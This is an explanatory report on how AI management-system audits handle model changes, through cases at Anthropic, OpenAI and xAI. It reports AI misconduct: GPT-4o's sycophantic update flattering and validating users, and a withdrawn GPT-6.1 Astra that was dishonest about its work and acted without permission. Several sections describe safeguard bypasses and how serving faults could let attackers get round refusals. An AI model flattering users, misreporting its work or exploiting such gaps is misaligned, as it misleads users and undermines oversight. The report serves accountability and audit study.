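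Anthropic spent about two weeks reviewing the report with the government, Amazon and others. It ran the same tasks on other models and found that several less capable ones, including its own Opus 4.8, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even the small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit. Anthropic concluded that the technique had exposed only routine defensive work of the kind Fable 5's filters block as a precaution.

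Anthropic nevertheless trained a new safety classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks those that look dangerous. The company says the classifier stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding. When the classifier blocks a request, the user gets a notice and Opus 4.8 answers instead. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

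Anthropic describes no retraining of Fable 5 itself, so customers apparently got back the same weights, but the serving configuration had changed. A programmer who sent a harmless request under the name Fable 5 on 10 June and repeated it under the same name on 2 July might have received the second answer from a different model.

Anthropic did, in substance, reassess the risk. It worked out what the bypass made possible, compared that with what other models could already do, added a control and tested the result before bringing the model back. According to Anthropic, researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extremely strong. Most of this account comes from Anthropic, which wanted its product back on sale, though outsiders could check the comparison with other models. The account does not mention ISO/IEC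 42001 or Schellman, so the auditor would have to determine whether the review also produced the records that clause 8.2 requires.

Clause 8.2 calls for reassessment when there is a significant change, which makes it hard to apply to this episode. On 12 June, somebody had learned something new about the model, but the model itself had not changed. A sensible developer would treat the new information as a reason to reassess, and an auditor could argue that the government's order was itself a significant change in circumstances. The clause is easier to apply to the new classifier, which was a planned change that Anthropic could assess before putting it into service.

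Whether the bypass was a nonconformity depends on what Anthropic's release criteria allowed. Anthropic deliberately sets its filters to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that a minor bypass unblocks only requests within this safety margin. According to Anthropic, the Amazon technique did only that, so Fable 5 would still have met the release criteria if they allowed minor bypasses.

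Anthropic also changed its procedures. It began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners on a draft method for scoring the severity of a bypass. Severity in the draft depends on how much capability the bypass adds, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. Anthropic said it was creating a team to monitor reports of bypasses around the clock, and it opened a programme for outside researchers to submit them. These are changes to the management system, so Schellman may have had a stronger claim to be told about the monitoring team than about the new filter.

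The whole episode fits between two yearly audits. The government acted three days after launch, the model was back within three weeks, and Anthropic released its successor, Fable 5.1, 84 days after the original launch. An auditor arriving in January 2027 would review how Anthropic handled a problem with a model it had since replaced twice.

### Amazon's audit with no findings

AWS announced its certificate in November 2024. According to Patil, in *AWS successfully completed its first surveillance audit for ISO 42001:2023*, it was the first major cloud provider to do so. The certificate covered four services: Amazon Bedrock, which gives customers access to AI models; the workplace assistant Amazon Q Business; a tool that extracts text from documents; and a tool that transcribes speech. Patil reports that AWS completed its first surveillance audit in November 2025 "with no findings".

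AWS tells its customers that Schellman is its certification body too. It says the certificate covers "the AWS AI management process" for the listed services, and warns customers that using AWS does not by itself make them certified. By the same reasoning, Amazon's certificate does not cover a company that supplies a model on Bedrock, and the auditors did not audit that company when they certified Amazon.

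Bedrock changed in the year before the audit. Anthropic alone launched six models between the start of 2025 and the end of October. At least one of them, Sonnet 4, was on Bedrock by 12 August 2025, when Anthropic announced that the model could take in up to a million tokens (short pieces of text) at a time on Bedrock and on Anthropic's own API, up from the standard limit of 200,000. So within the first year of Amazon's certificate, a supplier's model was added to the catalogue and then changed. Patil does not say how many models were added or removed, or whether the auditors looked at any of these changes.

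"No findings" presumably means that the auditors recorded no nonconformities in what they examined. This is a good result, and more informative than a certificate remaining valid. But it concerns Amazon's process, which for another company's model can include reading the supplier's documentation, testing the model, deciding how to offer it and monitoring it for problems. Amazon cannot change how the supplier trained the model. If Anthropic had skipped a risk assessment for Sonnet 4, Amazon's audit could still have ended with no findings, provided that Amazon had done its own part.

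Anthropic's certificate fills some of this gap, since Schellman also audits Anthropic. But the two audits have separate scopes, and a responsibility could be missed in the handover between the companies. Anthropic notes that Bedrock sets its own retirement dates. When Anthropic retired Haiku 3.5 from its API in February 2026, the model remained available on Bedrock. Someone still had to monitor its behavior there, and an auditor of either company could usefully ask who was responsible for that.

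The Fable 5 report is a hopeful sign in this respect, because Amazon's researchers tested another company's model and found something its maker had to address. It is not clear from Anthropic's account whether they did this as part of the process that Schellman audits, but a cloud provider would want this kind of check in that process.

### Google and OpenAI

Google received its certificate after Amazon and before Anthropic. *Google Cloud's commitment to responsible AI is now ISO/IEC certified* (Manfra, 2024) announced the accredited certificate for Google Cloud's AI management system on 18 December 2024. A later Google Cloud page, *ISO/IEC 42001*, lists Google Cloud Platform, Google Workspace and the Gemini app as "certified", though these products only define the certificate's scope. That scope may or may not cover how Google trains the models behind the Gemini app.

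OpenAI's certification status is less clear. On its security page in mid-2026, OpenAI wrote that it "maintains an ISO/IEC 42001:2023 AI Management System" for its consumer and business products and models. Just above that, it wrote that it maintains "certifications" for information security and privacy. The difference in wording may matter, because a company can follow the standard without hiring a certification body.

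OpenAI's other pages give no evidence that it holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Its *Trust Portal* and *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* list the same four ISO certifications, which cover security, cloud services and privacy. *Product compliance status* (2026), updated on 28 July, lists three audit programmes for OpenAI's enterprise products, none of which is for AI management.

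Websites that track such claims disagree. Efros reported no ISO/IEC 42001 attestation for OpenAI as of May 2026, while StackPosture marked the certification as verified on 10 June, based on an OpenAI page. They could both be right if OpenAI gained a certificate in between, but it is at least as likely that StackPosture read the sentence about maintaining a system as a claim to be certified. Without a named issuer or a date, the safest conclusion is that OpenAI claims to follow the standard but has not clearly claimed a certificate.

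| Company | Certificate announced | Scope, in the company's description | Published surveillance result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon (AWS) | November 2024 | Bedrock, Q Business, Textract, Transcribe | No findings, November 2025 |
| Google Cloud | 18 December 2024 | Google Cloud Platform, Workspace, Gemini app | Not given |
| Anthropic | 13 January 2025 | "Our AI management system" | Not given |
| OpenAI | No clear claim | Management system for consumer and business products and models | Not applicable |

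Anthropic's release count does not indicate how many models Google or OpenAI release in a year. The average wait of about six months for the next audit applies to any developer with yearly audits and steady releases, regardless of how often it releases models. The three companies with certificates received them within about two months of one another, so all three need to complete a full recertification audit by roughly the end of 2027 or the first days of 2028.

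### The four questions for a planned release

A developer almost certainly registers a new model as a change, because a company like Anthropic cannot launch one without a name, a price, documentation and many people's work. The public announcement also gives the auditor something to check the internal records against. The weaker point is how the developer classifies the change, since an "incremental update" might go through a lighter procedure than a new generation.

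There is public evidence that Anthropic did serious work on risk before it launched Fable 5. In the month before launch, it doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its cyber safeguards. It also accepted more false alarms so that it could release the model widely, a choice it could hardly have made without some view of the risk. For most of the other 18 models, the release notes describe features and prices, and the evidence of a risk assessment would be in the company's own files.

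Researchers at another company found a way around Fable 5's safeguards within three days of its launch. Anthropic had said when it released the model that it expected outsiders to find some, and its own tests had not led it to block this one.

The certification body could learn of an announced release from the news the same day. Its first scheduled chance to examine the file on that release is the next surveillance audit, six months later on average, and with a dozen releases to choose from, it may well examine the file on a different one.

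## The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025

Developers also change models without renaming them. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it had made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users and agreed with them when it should not have. OpenAI said the update had gone through its normal review.

### From release to rollback

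OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Sam Altman, the chief executive, posted on Friday that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality". Neowin (2025) noted that OpenAI shared no new benchmark results and had not yet offered the new version to developers through its API. The entry in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* mentioned memory, problem-solving and "subtle changes to the way it responds".

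CTV News reported that users were soon sharing bizarre replies on social media. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats an example from Bloomberg in which ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger pangs and dizziness at the request of someone pretending to have an eating disorder. OpenAI later acknowledged that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as expected, and Altman publicly called it "too sycophant-y and annoying". Late that night the company changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI therefore took about three days to recognise the problem and five to remove the model. According to the company's earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time.

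### What OpenAI changed in training

The update combined several changes that OpenAI had tested separately. The most important was probably a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give in ChatGPT. In reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, reward signals score the model's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Other changes concerned memory and fresher data.

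Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so a model trained on their ratings can learn to agree too much. A developer that assesses each change separately can miss an effect like this, which appears only when the changes are combined.

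### How the update passed its review

OpenAI first ran offline tests, using fixed sets of prompts to assess skills such as mathematics and coding, as well as chat performance and personality. The results generally looked good. Its safety tests could block a launch, but they mostly covered malicious users seeking harmful help, along with high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. OpenAI also tested for hallucination (making things up) and deception, but used those tests more to track progress than to stop releases.

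OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small share of users and comparing their ratings and usage with everyone else's. These users seemed to like it, but their approval was weak evidence about whether the model was sycophantic, since people who enjoy flattery will rate it highly.

Some of the expert testers who talked to the model also reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy to check their suspicion. Its staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but this work was not yet part of the release process. The metrics were good and only a few experts were uneasy, so OpenAI launched the update, a decision it described a week later as "the wrong call".

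The Decoder, summarising a New York Times investigation, reports that the new version, labelled "HH" inside OpenAI, did well in A/B tests because users came back more often. The team responsible for the model's tone reportedly found it too sycophantic and warned against releasing it, but management approved it to prioritise engagement. In OpenAI's milder account, hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some testers were more concerned about tone and style.

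The difference matters for any audit. By OpenAI's account, the main fault was a missing test, which the company could add. If the newspaper is right, staff had identified the risk without a test, and the fault was in how managers weighed their warning against a commercial benefit.

### What ISO/IEC 42001 would have required

OpenAI has not clearly claimed an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, so applying the standard here is hypothetical. The first of the four questions is easy to answer for this update. OpenAI planned it, tested it and formally decided to launch it, so the company would certainly have registered it as a change under clause 8.1.

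It is less certain that OpenAI would have had to assess the risk first, because it expected "a fairly subtle update" and might not have counted it as a significant change. In a full assessment, staff would have had good reason to list sycophancy, since they were already discussing it. OpenAI would then have had to treat the risk or formally accept it. That would have improved on the discussions, which had not yet produced a release test.

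No clause directly requires a test for sycophancy, because control A.6.2.4 lets the developer choose its tests. An auditor could still have argued from OpenAI's documents that one was needed. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy. If that counts as a requirement for the model, control A.6.2.5 obliges the developer to make sure the model meets it before deployment, which is hard to do without testing for sycophancy.

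OpenAI could reply that the Model Spec describes aims rather than release criteria, and that nobody can test every line of it before every update. The auditor would probably have the better argument, because OpenAI's staff already knew about the risk. But even if the auditor had prevailed, OpenAI would only have gained a test for that risk, without a score that a model had to reach before release. Its existing deception tests generally did not stop a launch. Still, OpenAI would have found a poor score harder to set aside than a feeling that something was off.

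OpenAI's pre-release tests did not detect the update's sycophancy. The company recognised the problem after release, through monitoring that included user feedback, while users were complaining in public. There may have been earlier signs. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that Altman and other leaders received a wave of puzzling emails in March, before the update, from people having "incredible conversations" with ChatGPT. These were not ordinary complaints, and their importance is easier to see in hindsight. Still, a procedure for passing such messages to the people who design the tests might have led to a sycophancy test before April. Surveillance auditors already review complaint handling, so they could reasonably ask about such a procedure.

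A certification body could have read about the failure in the news that weekend. But with a surveillance audit due in November, it would not have been scheduled to examine the records until more than six months after the rollback.

### What an auditor could have added

By November, an auditor would have had little to add about the immediate cause. On 2 May, OpenAI had disclosed that a test was missing, that testers had doubts, and that its decision to release the update was a mistake. After so much publicity, any auditor would have known which file to choose.

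The auditor could, however, have read the testers' notes to find out whether they had reported vague unease or specifically warned about sycophancy. If the procedure did not say who could overrule the testers, or on what grounds, the auditor could have asked OpenAI to justify the omission, but probably could not have recorded a nonconformity.

An auditor could have been more useful before the update, by comparing the Model Spec with the list of release tests. This would have shown which intended behaviours had no test, even if the auditor did not suspect sycophancy in particular. It would probably have turned up many other gaps, and an auditor with less than a week on site would have struggled to tell which were urgent.

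### Whether OpenAI learned from the failure

Defenders of management systems have a good reply to all this. No procedure anticipates every problem, and clause 10.2 on corrective action is there so that a developer learns from a failure and does not repeat it. OpenAI did much of what the clause requires, even though nobody was auditing it against the standard. It withdrew the update, investigated the cause and promised to:

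- treat behaviour problems such as hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good";
- add sycophancy tests to its release process and improve its other tests;
- give more weight to expert testers, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch;
- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

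A little over three months later, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported results from a sycophancy test. On a scale where lower is better, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 and its successor, gpt-5-main, scored 0.052. In early measurements on real traffic, sycophancy was 69% less common with the new model for free users and 75% less common for paying users. The test scores call for some caution because OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, and a model can learn to score well under a particular scoring method. The measurements on real traffic are more reassuring, although OpenAI made those itself too.

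To address a related problem, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model on 3 October 2025 to respond better to people in distress, with help from more than 170 mental health experts. It created new sets of tests for the update and published its safety evaluations 24 days after release in its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025).

The sycophancy test has since become harder to track. Neither OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) nor OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for an August update to ChatGPT, has a section on sycophancy, though both report scores for emotional reliance and mental health. OpenAI may well still run the test internally, and an auditor could find out in a few minutes. A yearly audit suits this kind of question because companies are more likely to let a promise lapse after a year than after a week.

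Outside researchers have found that sycophancy persists across the industry. In *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026), a simulated user pressed eight models over five messages in each of 390 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gave in to or flattered the user in 27.4% of them, and rates across the eight models ranged from 26.2% to 64.4%. The researchers designed the scenarios to provoke sycophancy, so these are not rates for ordinary use. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) placed the older GPT-5.4 in the low to middle part of a group of ten models. Neither comparison included the withdrawn version of GPT-4o, so they don't show how much OpenAI's models have improved since April 2025.

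*FIGS* also shows how a developer could test for sycophancy and still miss it. In the baseline runs, 94% of the failures came after the model's first reply, so a test of single replies would catch very few of them. Correcting sycophancy can also cause other problems. When Pulipaka and colleagues instructed GPT-6 Astra to put accuracy first, its sycophancy rate fell to 3.1%, but in a separate set of scenarios, the share in which it ignored or misrepresented the user's feelings rose from 0.9% to 15.5%. A developer that checked only for reduced sycophancy would have missed that increase.

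OpenAI has partly kept its promise about announcements. In January 2026 it announced a change to the system prompt that made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational, a small adjustment that a company might easily leave out. But its release notes for four updates to its Instant models between February and May 2026 describe improvements and mention no known limitations in the models' behaviour. On 10 January 2026 it also shortened GPT-5.2 Thinking's reasoning time at two settings and, by accident, at a third. It explained the cuts and corrected the mistake in a release note dated 4 February, 25 days later.

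The best evidence that behaviour can now stop a launch came in September 2026, when OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model was not always honest about what it had done and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. Deception was on OpenAI's 2025 list of reasons to block a launch, so OpenAI kept its promise even though that meant giving up a major release. The 2025 failure, however, involved an update that OpenAI considered subtle.

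Closer monitoring may help more with small updates. In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew a new version of another model, o4-mini, less than a week after deploying it, because of a rise in flagged content. That was no faster than the GPT-4o rollback, but this time OpenAI credited its own automated tools with detecting the problem.

In the August 2026 update, the new version of GPT-5.6 Sol did worse than the previous ChatGPT model on a deliberately difficult test of long conversations about self-harm. The share of replies that complied with OpenAI's policy fell from 96.7% to 90.1%, so the share of non-compliant replies tripled. OpenAI reported that the decline was statistically significant. It released the model anyway, because trials with real users had shown no increase in undesirable responses, and said it would investigate why the two kinds of test gave different results.

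This release differed from the April 2025 update in some ways. The trials looked for bad responses instead of asking whether users liked the model, OpenAI published the poor result, and the new version still scored better than the one from May. But OpenAI had again let reassuring results from live trials outweigh a warning from another part of its review, after promising to block launches over such warnings. An auditor could ask who made that decision, and how low a self-harm score would have stopped the release.

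## Serving faults at Anthropic in August and September 2025

OpenAI knew that it was changing GPT-4o, but Anthropic made several of its Claude models worse by accident in August 2025 and took weeks to work out what had happened. Anthropic had held its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for about seven months by then.

In *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues*, Anthropic's technical account of 17 September, McAllister (2025) traced the decline to three separate faults in the serving configuration and described no change to any model's weights. Willison (2025), in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, noted that Anthropic has said it does not change a released model's weights without changing the version number. Using a pinned version therefore did not protect customers from these faults.

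### What went wrong

| Fault | Began | Fixed | Models | Share affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 Aug | From 4 Sep, everywhere by 18 Sep | Sonnet 4 | 0.8% of requests at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| Corrupted output | 25 Aug | 28 Aug (Opus), 2 Sep (Sonnet) | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Not given |
| Error in selecting the next word | 25 or 26 Aug | 4 Sep (Haiku), 12 Sep (Opus) | Haiku 3.5, probably Opus 3, possibly Sonnet 4 | Not given |

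The first fault began on 5 August, while Anthropic was setting up servers on which Sonnet 4 could take in up to a million tokens at once. Anthropic mistakenly sent some shorter requests to those servers, which produced worse answers. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, and accidentally misdirected many more requests, with the worst hour coming on 31 August.

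About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. This is far higher than the share of requests that were misrouted, because each programmer sends many messages. The routing was also "sticky", meaning that after one message went to a wrong server, later ones usually did too. Some users therefore got poor answers for a whole session, while others noticed nothing. The fault rarely affected customers who reached Claude through other companies' clouds. It affected at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock and almost none on Google's cloud.

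The second fault was a wrong setting on servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. A feature meant to speed up text generation occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. Answers to questions in English could include a Thai or Chinese word mid-text, and code could contain obvious syntax errors.

The third fault affected the choice of each next word. A model gives every candidate word a probability, and software then picks at random from the most likely ones. Finding those means sorting the candidates, which is slow when the model runs across many chips, so Anthropic used a faster, approximate method that was supposed to make mistakes only among the unlikely candidates. Under certain conditions, it dropped the most likely candidate instead. After "The capital of France is", for example, it could drop "Paris", which should be far ahead of the rest, and the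 software would choose from the remaining candidates.

Anthropic had seen a version of this problem in December 2024 and added a workaround. In August 2025, its engineers corrected a mismatch between two levels of numerical precision, which they believed was the real cause, and removed the workaround. The workaround had also been hiding the fault in the approximate method. That fault came and went depending on how many requests the chips were processing together and whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic has since switched to exact sorting, which is slightly less efficient.

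### Why detection took weeks

Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic found their reports hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback. It started investigating late in the month, after the complaints became more frequent and persistent. By then the faults overlapped, and each produced different symptoms at different rates on different hardware. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but staff did not immediately connect the increase with that day's load-balancing change, because the change was routine.

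Anthropic usually tested changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance measurements and spot checks by engineers, and deployed them to a small group first. But the evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting" (quoted in Willison, 2025, *Anthropic*), partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes.

Tests may also have missed the fault because it affected so few requests. If Anthropic had sent a 500-question test through the same routing as its users' requests in early August, when 0.8% were misrouted, about four questions would have reached the wrong servers. Even if the model had failed all four, its score would have fallen by less than one percentage point, which is easy to mistake for chance. A test run directly on a correctly configured server would have shown no drop at all.

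Anthropic's privacy rules also slowed the investigation by limiting when engineers can read conversations, especially ones that users have not submitted as feedback. These are good rules, but they left engineers without many of the examples they needed to reproduce the faults. In its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic thanked users for detailed reports that had helped it identify and isolate the bugs.

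Anthropic notices outright failures much faster. On 16 June 2026, about 10% of requests to its Sonnet and Opus models began to fail at 17:23 UTC. Anthropic posted a public notice six minutes later, according to its *Elevated errors across many models* (2026). Software can count failed requests, but a fluent answer that is slightly worse than usual looks like a successful request.

### Whether the new monitoring helped

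In September 2025, Anthropic said it had developed evaluations that more reliably distinguish a working setup from a broken one. It said it would also run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve its users, where a routing error would show up. It promised better tools for investigating users' reports while protecting their privacy, and it added a check for unexpected characters to its deployment process.

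The next big test came in spring 2026, when users complained for weeks that Claude Code had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April, again blamed three changes:

- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, which governs how long the model thinks before it answers. It reversed this on 7 April, after 34 days.
- On 26 March, it introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in any session that had been idle for over an hour. Claude carried on working but increasingly forgot why it had made its choices. The fix took 15 days.
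- On 16 April, it added a line to the system prompt that limited the length of Claude's messages. A wider set of tests later included one that showed a 3% drop, and Anthropic removed the line after four days.

Only the second change was plainly a bug. Anthropic made the other two on purpose and misjudged their effects. It had told users in the product about the lower reasoning effort, and its own tests had shown much faster answers but slightly lower intelligence. Users objected soon after, so the month's delay was mostly because Anthropic was slow to change its mind.

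The bug is a better test of the monitoring. Before release, human and automated reviewers, several kinds of automated test and the company's own staff, who use the product every day, all failed to catch it. Two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce, and engineers needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause. Across the episode, neither internal use nor evaluations reproduced the problems at first. Anthropic said that users who sent feedback or posted reproducible examples ultimately made the fixes possible.

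*Thinking Depth Regression* (2026) recounts that one of those users, Stella Laurenzo, posted an analysis of 6,852 session files in early April. Anthropic was slower to respond publicly. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reported that for weeks the company had implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame.

The 2025 improvements may have helped, though. In the spring, Anthropic could immediately confirm that its API and the layer that runs the models were unaffected. It does not explain how, but continuous evaluations on live systems should make this possible. Anthropic had probably strengthened its monitoring where the earlier faults had occurred, but the new ones were in Claude Code, one layer up, where the company sets defaults, manages the conversation history and writes the system prompt.

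A smaller fault, in the software around Claude Code, lasted only two days. An engineer on the team said Anthropic introduced it on 26 January 2026 and rolled it back on 28 January. So the record since September 2025 shows no clear trend towards faster detection.

Another problem with relying on users is that they cannot tell a fault from a deliberate change. *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'* (Pearl, 2026) reports that a developer complained in November 2026 that Claude sabotaged machine learning research. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company does not degrade such answers when serving the model, but had limited some AI research skills when training Fable 5.2. If that is right, the developer had noticed a planned change to a new model, and that change should be in the model's release file. Anthropic still has to separate complaints like this one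 from reports of real faults.

### The duty to review unintended changes

Anthropic almost certainly recorded the deployments behind the 2025 faults, because it could date them and roll them back. Its records could not include effects it did not know about, so it could not carry out the duty in clause 8.1 to review unintended changes until someone noticed those effects.

From late August, Anthropic broadly did what the clause requires. It investigated, found the causes, reversed the changes and explained them in unusual detail. In the three weeks before, it arguably broke no rule, even though some customers were already getting worse answers. A developer that monitors poorly can still conform to the clause, and it will have fewer unintended changes to review than one that monitors well.

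Since the developer also decides what to monitor, an auditor would do better to start from Anthropic's own commitments. According to McAllister, the company has strict equivalence standards so that users get the same quality on any hardware. If those standards are part of its management system, the faults were a nonconformity, and clause 10.2 would have required Anthropic to look for similar cases.

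The dates suggest that the search for similar cases was slow. In its first public notice, which Willison quoted on 30 August, Anthropic said that Opus 4.1 had been degraded for 56.5 hours, until early on 28 August. That period matches when the model produced corrupted output, but Sonnet 4 kept producing corrupted text until 2 September. Anthropic fixed the selection error for Haiku 3.5 on 4 September but not for Opus 3 until 12 September, after users had reported problems with that model too.

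Anthropic probably did not carry out a formal risk assessment before these deployments, and the standard probably did not require one, since few developers would class a load-balancing adjustment as a significant change. An assessment might not have helped much anyway, because the assessors would have had to foresee a fault that the engineers who wrote the code had missed. Better tests and a quick way to reverse changes offer more protection against such faults than a formal assessment does.

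In both 2025 and 2026, users noticed the faults before Anthropic understood them. Schellman, the certification body, could have read about the 2025 faults as soon as Anthropic posted its first notice, and its first surveillance audit was due within four months of the full account. For the spring 2026 faults, the wait for a surveillance audit could be almost nine months.

### Whether the safeguards were affected

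In both episodes, Anthropic reported only a loss of quality. Neither account describes Claude giving dangerous help that it would normally refuse, or a safety filter that stopped working.

This is only modest reassurance. Safety evaluations were among the tests that failed to show the decline in 2025. The safeguards may have held up, or the tests may have been too insensitive to detect that they hadn't. Users' complaints are also much less useful for detecting weakened safeguards than for detecting faulty code, because someone who asks for help with a cyberattack and unexpectedly gets it has no reason to tell Anthropic.

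The same kinds of fault could weaken safeguards. When Claude refuses a request, the most likely first word might be "Sorry". If the software drops that word, the reply has to start differently, and the model may go on to answer the request. The effect could be small, because the model often recovers from other mistakes and might still refuse a sentence later. Measuring the effect would require a test on the faulty setup.

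A routing error could be worse if it sent Fable 5 requests to servers without the safeguards that distinguish the model from the restricted Mythos 5. If 0.8% of requests went to such servers, an attacker who sent the same request 100 times would have a better than even chance of reaching one at least once. Sticky routing would then tend to send the attacker's later requests to the same servers. Nothing suggests that this has happened, but such a fault could be a serious safety incident even if most users would never notice it.

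Poor code can also create security risks even when the model's safeguards work. Nolan reports that Dave Kennedy, who runs the security firm TrustedSec, said his team had measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code. That measure combined defects, security issues and task completion, so it does not isolate the security risk. Nolan also cites tests by Veracode, another security firm, in which Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of tasks. The much older Opus 4.1 did so in 51%, so these tests give little sign that the spring's faults made Claude's code less secure.

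### What an auditor could check in the records

A surveillance auditor could compare the dates of the first complaints with the deployment log to see how long each fault went unexamined, and why. The auditor could also ask whether Anthropic reran its safety evaluations on the faulty setups before dismantling them. If not, Anthropic may never know whether the faults affected its safeguards.

The most useful check would be on the new monitoring. Anthropic knows what the 2025 faults were, so it could recreate them on a test system and show the auditor whether its evaluations now detect them, and how quickly. This would still be an audit of the process, because the auditor would be checking whether a corrective action worked rather than grading Claude's answers.

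Auditors should have more to examine at the second audit. In April 2026, Anthropic promised to run a broad set of evaluations for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and said it had built tools to make such changes easier to review and audit. It also promised to introduce changes gradually if they might make the model less capable. An auditor could pick a few prompt changes from the summer and ask for the test results. The auditor could also reasonably ask why the corrective actions of September 2025 had not covered Claude Code's defaults and prompts.

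Schellman may have asked all of these questions, but no public document appears to show that a surveillance audit examined the faults. Neither of Anthropic's accounts mentions the certificate or an outside auditor.

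## Unreviewed changes to Grok's instructions in 2025

Two changes to Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company xAI, went live without review in 2025, whereas OpenAI had reviewed its April update to GPT-4o and then made a bad decision. In May, an xAI employee edited Grok's system prompt without the required approval. In July, a software update accidentally restored some old instructions, and Grok posted antisemitic messages until xAI switched it off.

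Both episodes happened on X, Musk's social network, where Grok replies publicly to users who tag it in a post. xAI has since become a subsidiary of SpaceX under the name SpaceXSI, according to *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026).

### How much a few lines can change

Retraining a model takes time, and a developer normally tests the result before release. A system prompt is text that someone with access can rewrite in minutes, and the next reply will reflect the new wording even though the weights are the same.

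The New York Times measured how xAI's prompt changes affected Grok's answers, as reported in The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. Its reporters asked Grok 41 political questions through the API, each time adding a system prompt that xAI had used on X. With the prompt from 16 May, Grok declined to say whether the American left or right had been more violent since 2016, but with the 6 July prompt it answered that the left was associated with more violent incidents. By 11 July, xAI's edits had moved the answers to the right on more than half the questions. Grok still leaned left on abortion and discrimination, so the prompt did not control everything. The test was small and covered only political slant, but changing only the prompt is a good way to isolate its effect.

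The prompt is also one of Grok's safeguards. In its Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework, xAI (2025) lists system prompts among the measures that make its models refuse clearly criminal requests. An employee who can edit the prompt without anyone else's approval can therefore weaken a safeguard.

### The edit of 14 May

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, an xAI employee changed Grok's prompt so that it would give a specific response on a political topic. For a few hours, Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. When a baseball podcast asked for a player's statistics, Grok supplied them and then discussed attacks on white farmers, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025).

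Users noticed because the replies were public and strange. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, sent Grok a photo from a dog show and got an answer about South Africa. She told the Associated Press (Newsday, 2025) that someone had clearly hard-coded the response, since Grok kept making nearly identical points. The replies seemed to have stopped by Thursday. Late that day, almost two days after the edit, xAI said the change had violated its policies and "circumvented" its code review for prompts.

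A similar change had come to light in February, when users found an instruction in Grok's prompt to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said that an employee had added it without asking anyone and that xAI removed it once people pointed it out. He said the system was "working as it should", Fortune (2025) reported. Users could read the prompt, and their complaints got the line removed, but this public review came only after the edit had taken effect.

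After the May episode, xAI promised three remedies, which IT-Online reported largely in the company's words:

- publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so that the public could comment on every change;
- add checks so that employees could not modify the prompt without review;
- set up a round-the-clock team to respond to bad answers that automated systems missed.

### Sixteen hours in July

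xAI published the prompts within days. Then in June, Musk objected to an answer about right-wing violence, complained that Grok was "parroting legacy media" and said he was working on it. On 6 July, xAI published a rewritten prompt that encouraged Grok to make politically incorrect claims if it could substantiate them, according to Saeedy (2025), in *Why xAI's Grok Went Rogue*.

At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, xAI updated some of the software that prepares posts for the Grok bot. The update unexpectedly added a set of instructions that xAI had stopped using. The update was live for 16 hours before the company disabled the bot on the afternoon of 8 July, according to the xAI statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). The underlying language model had not changed.

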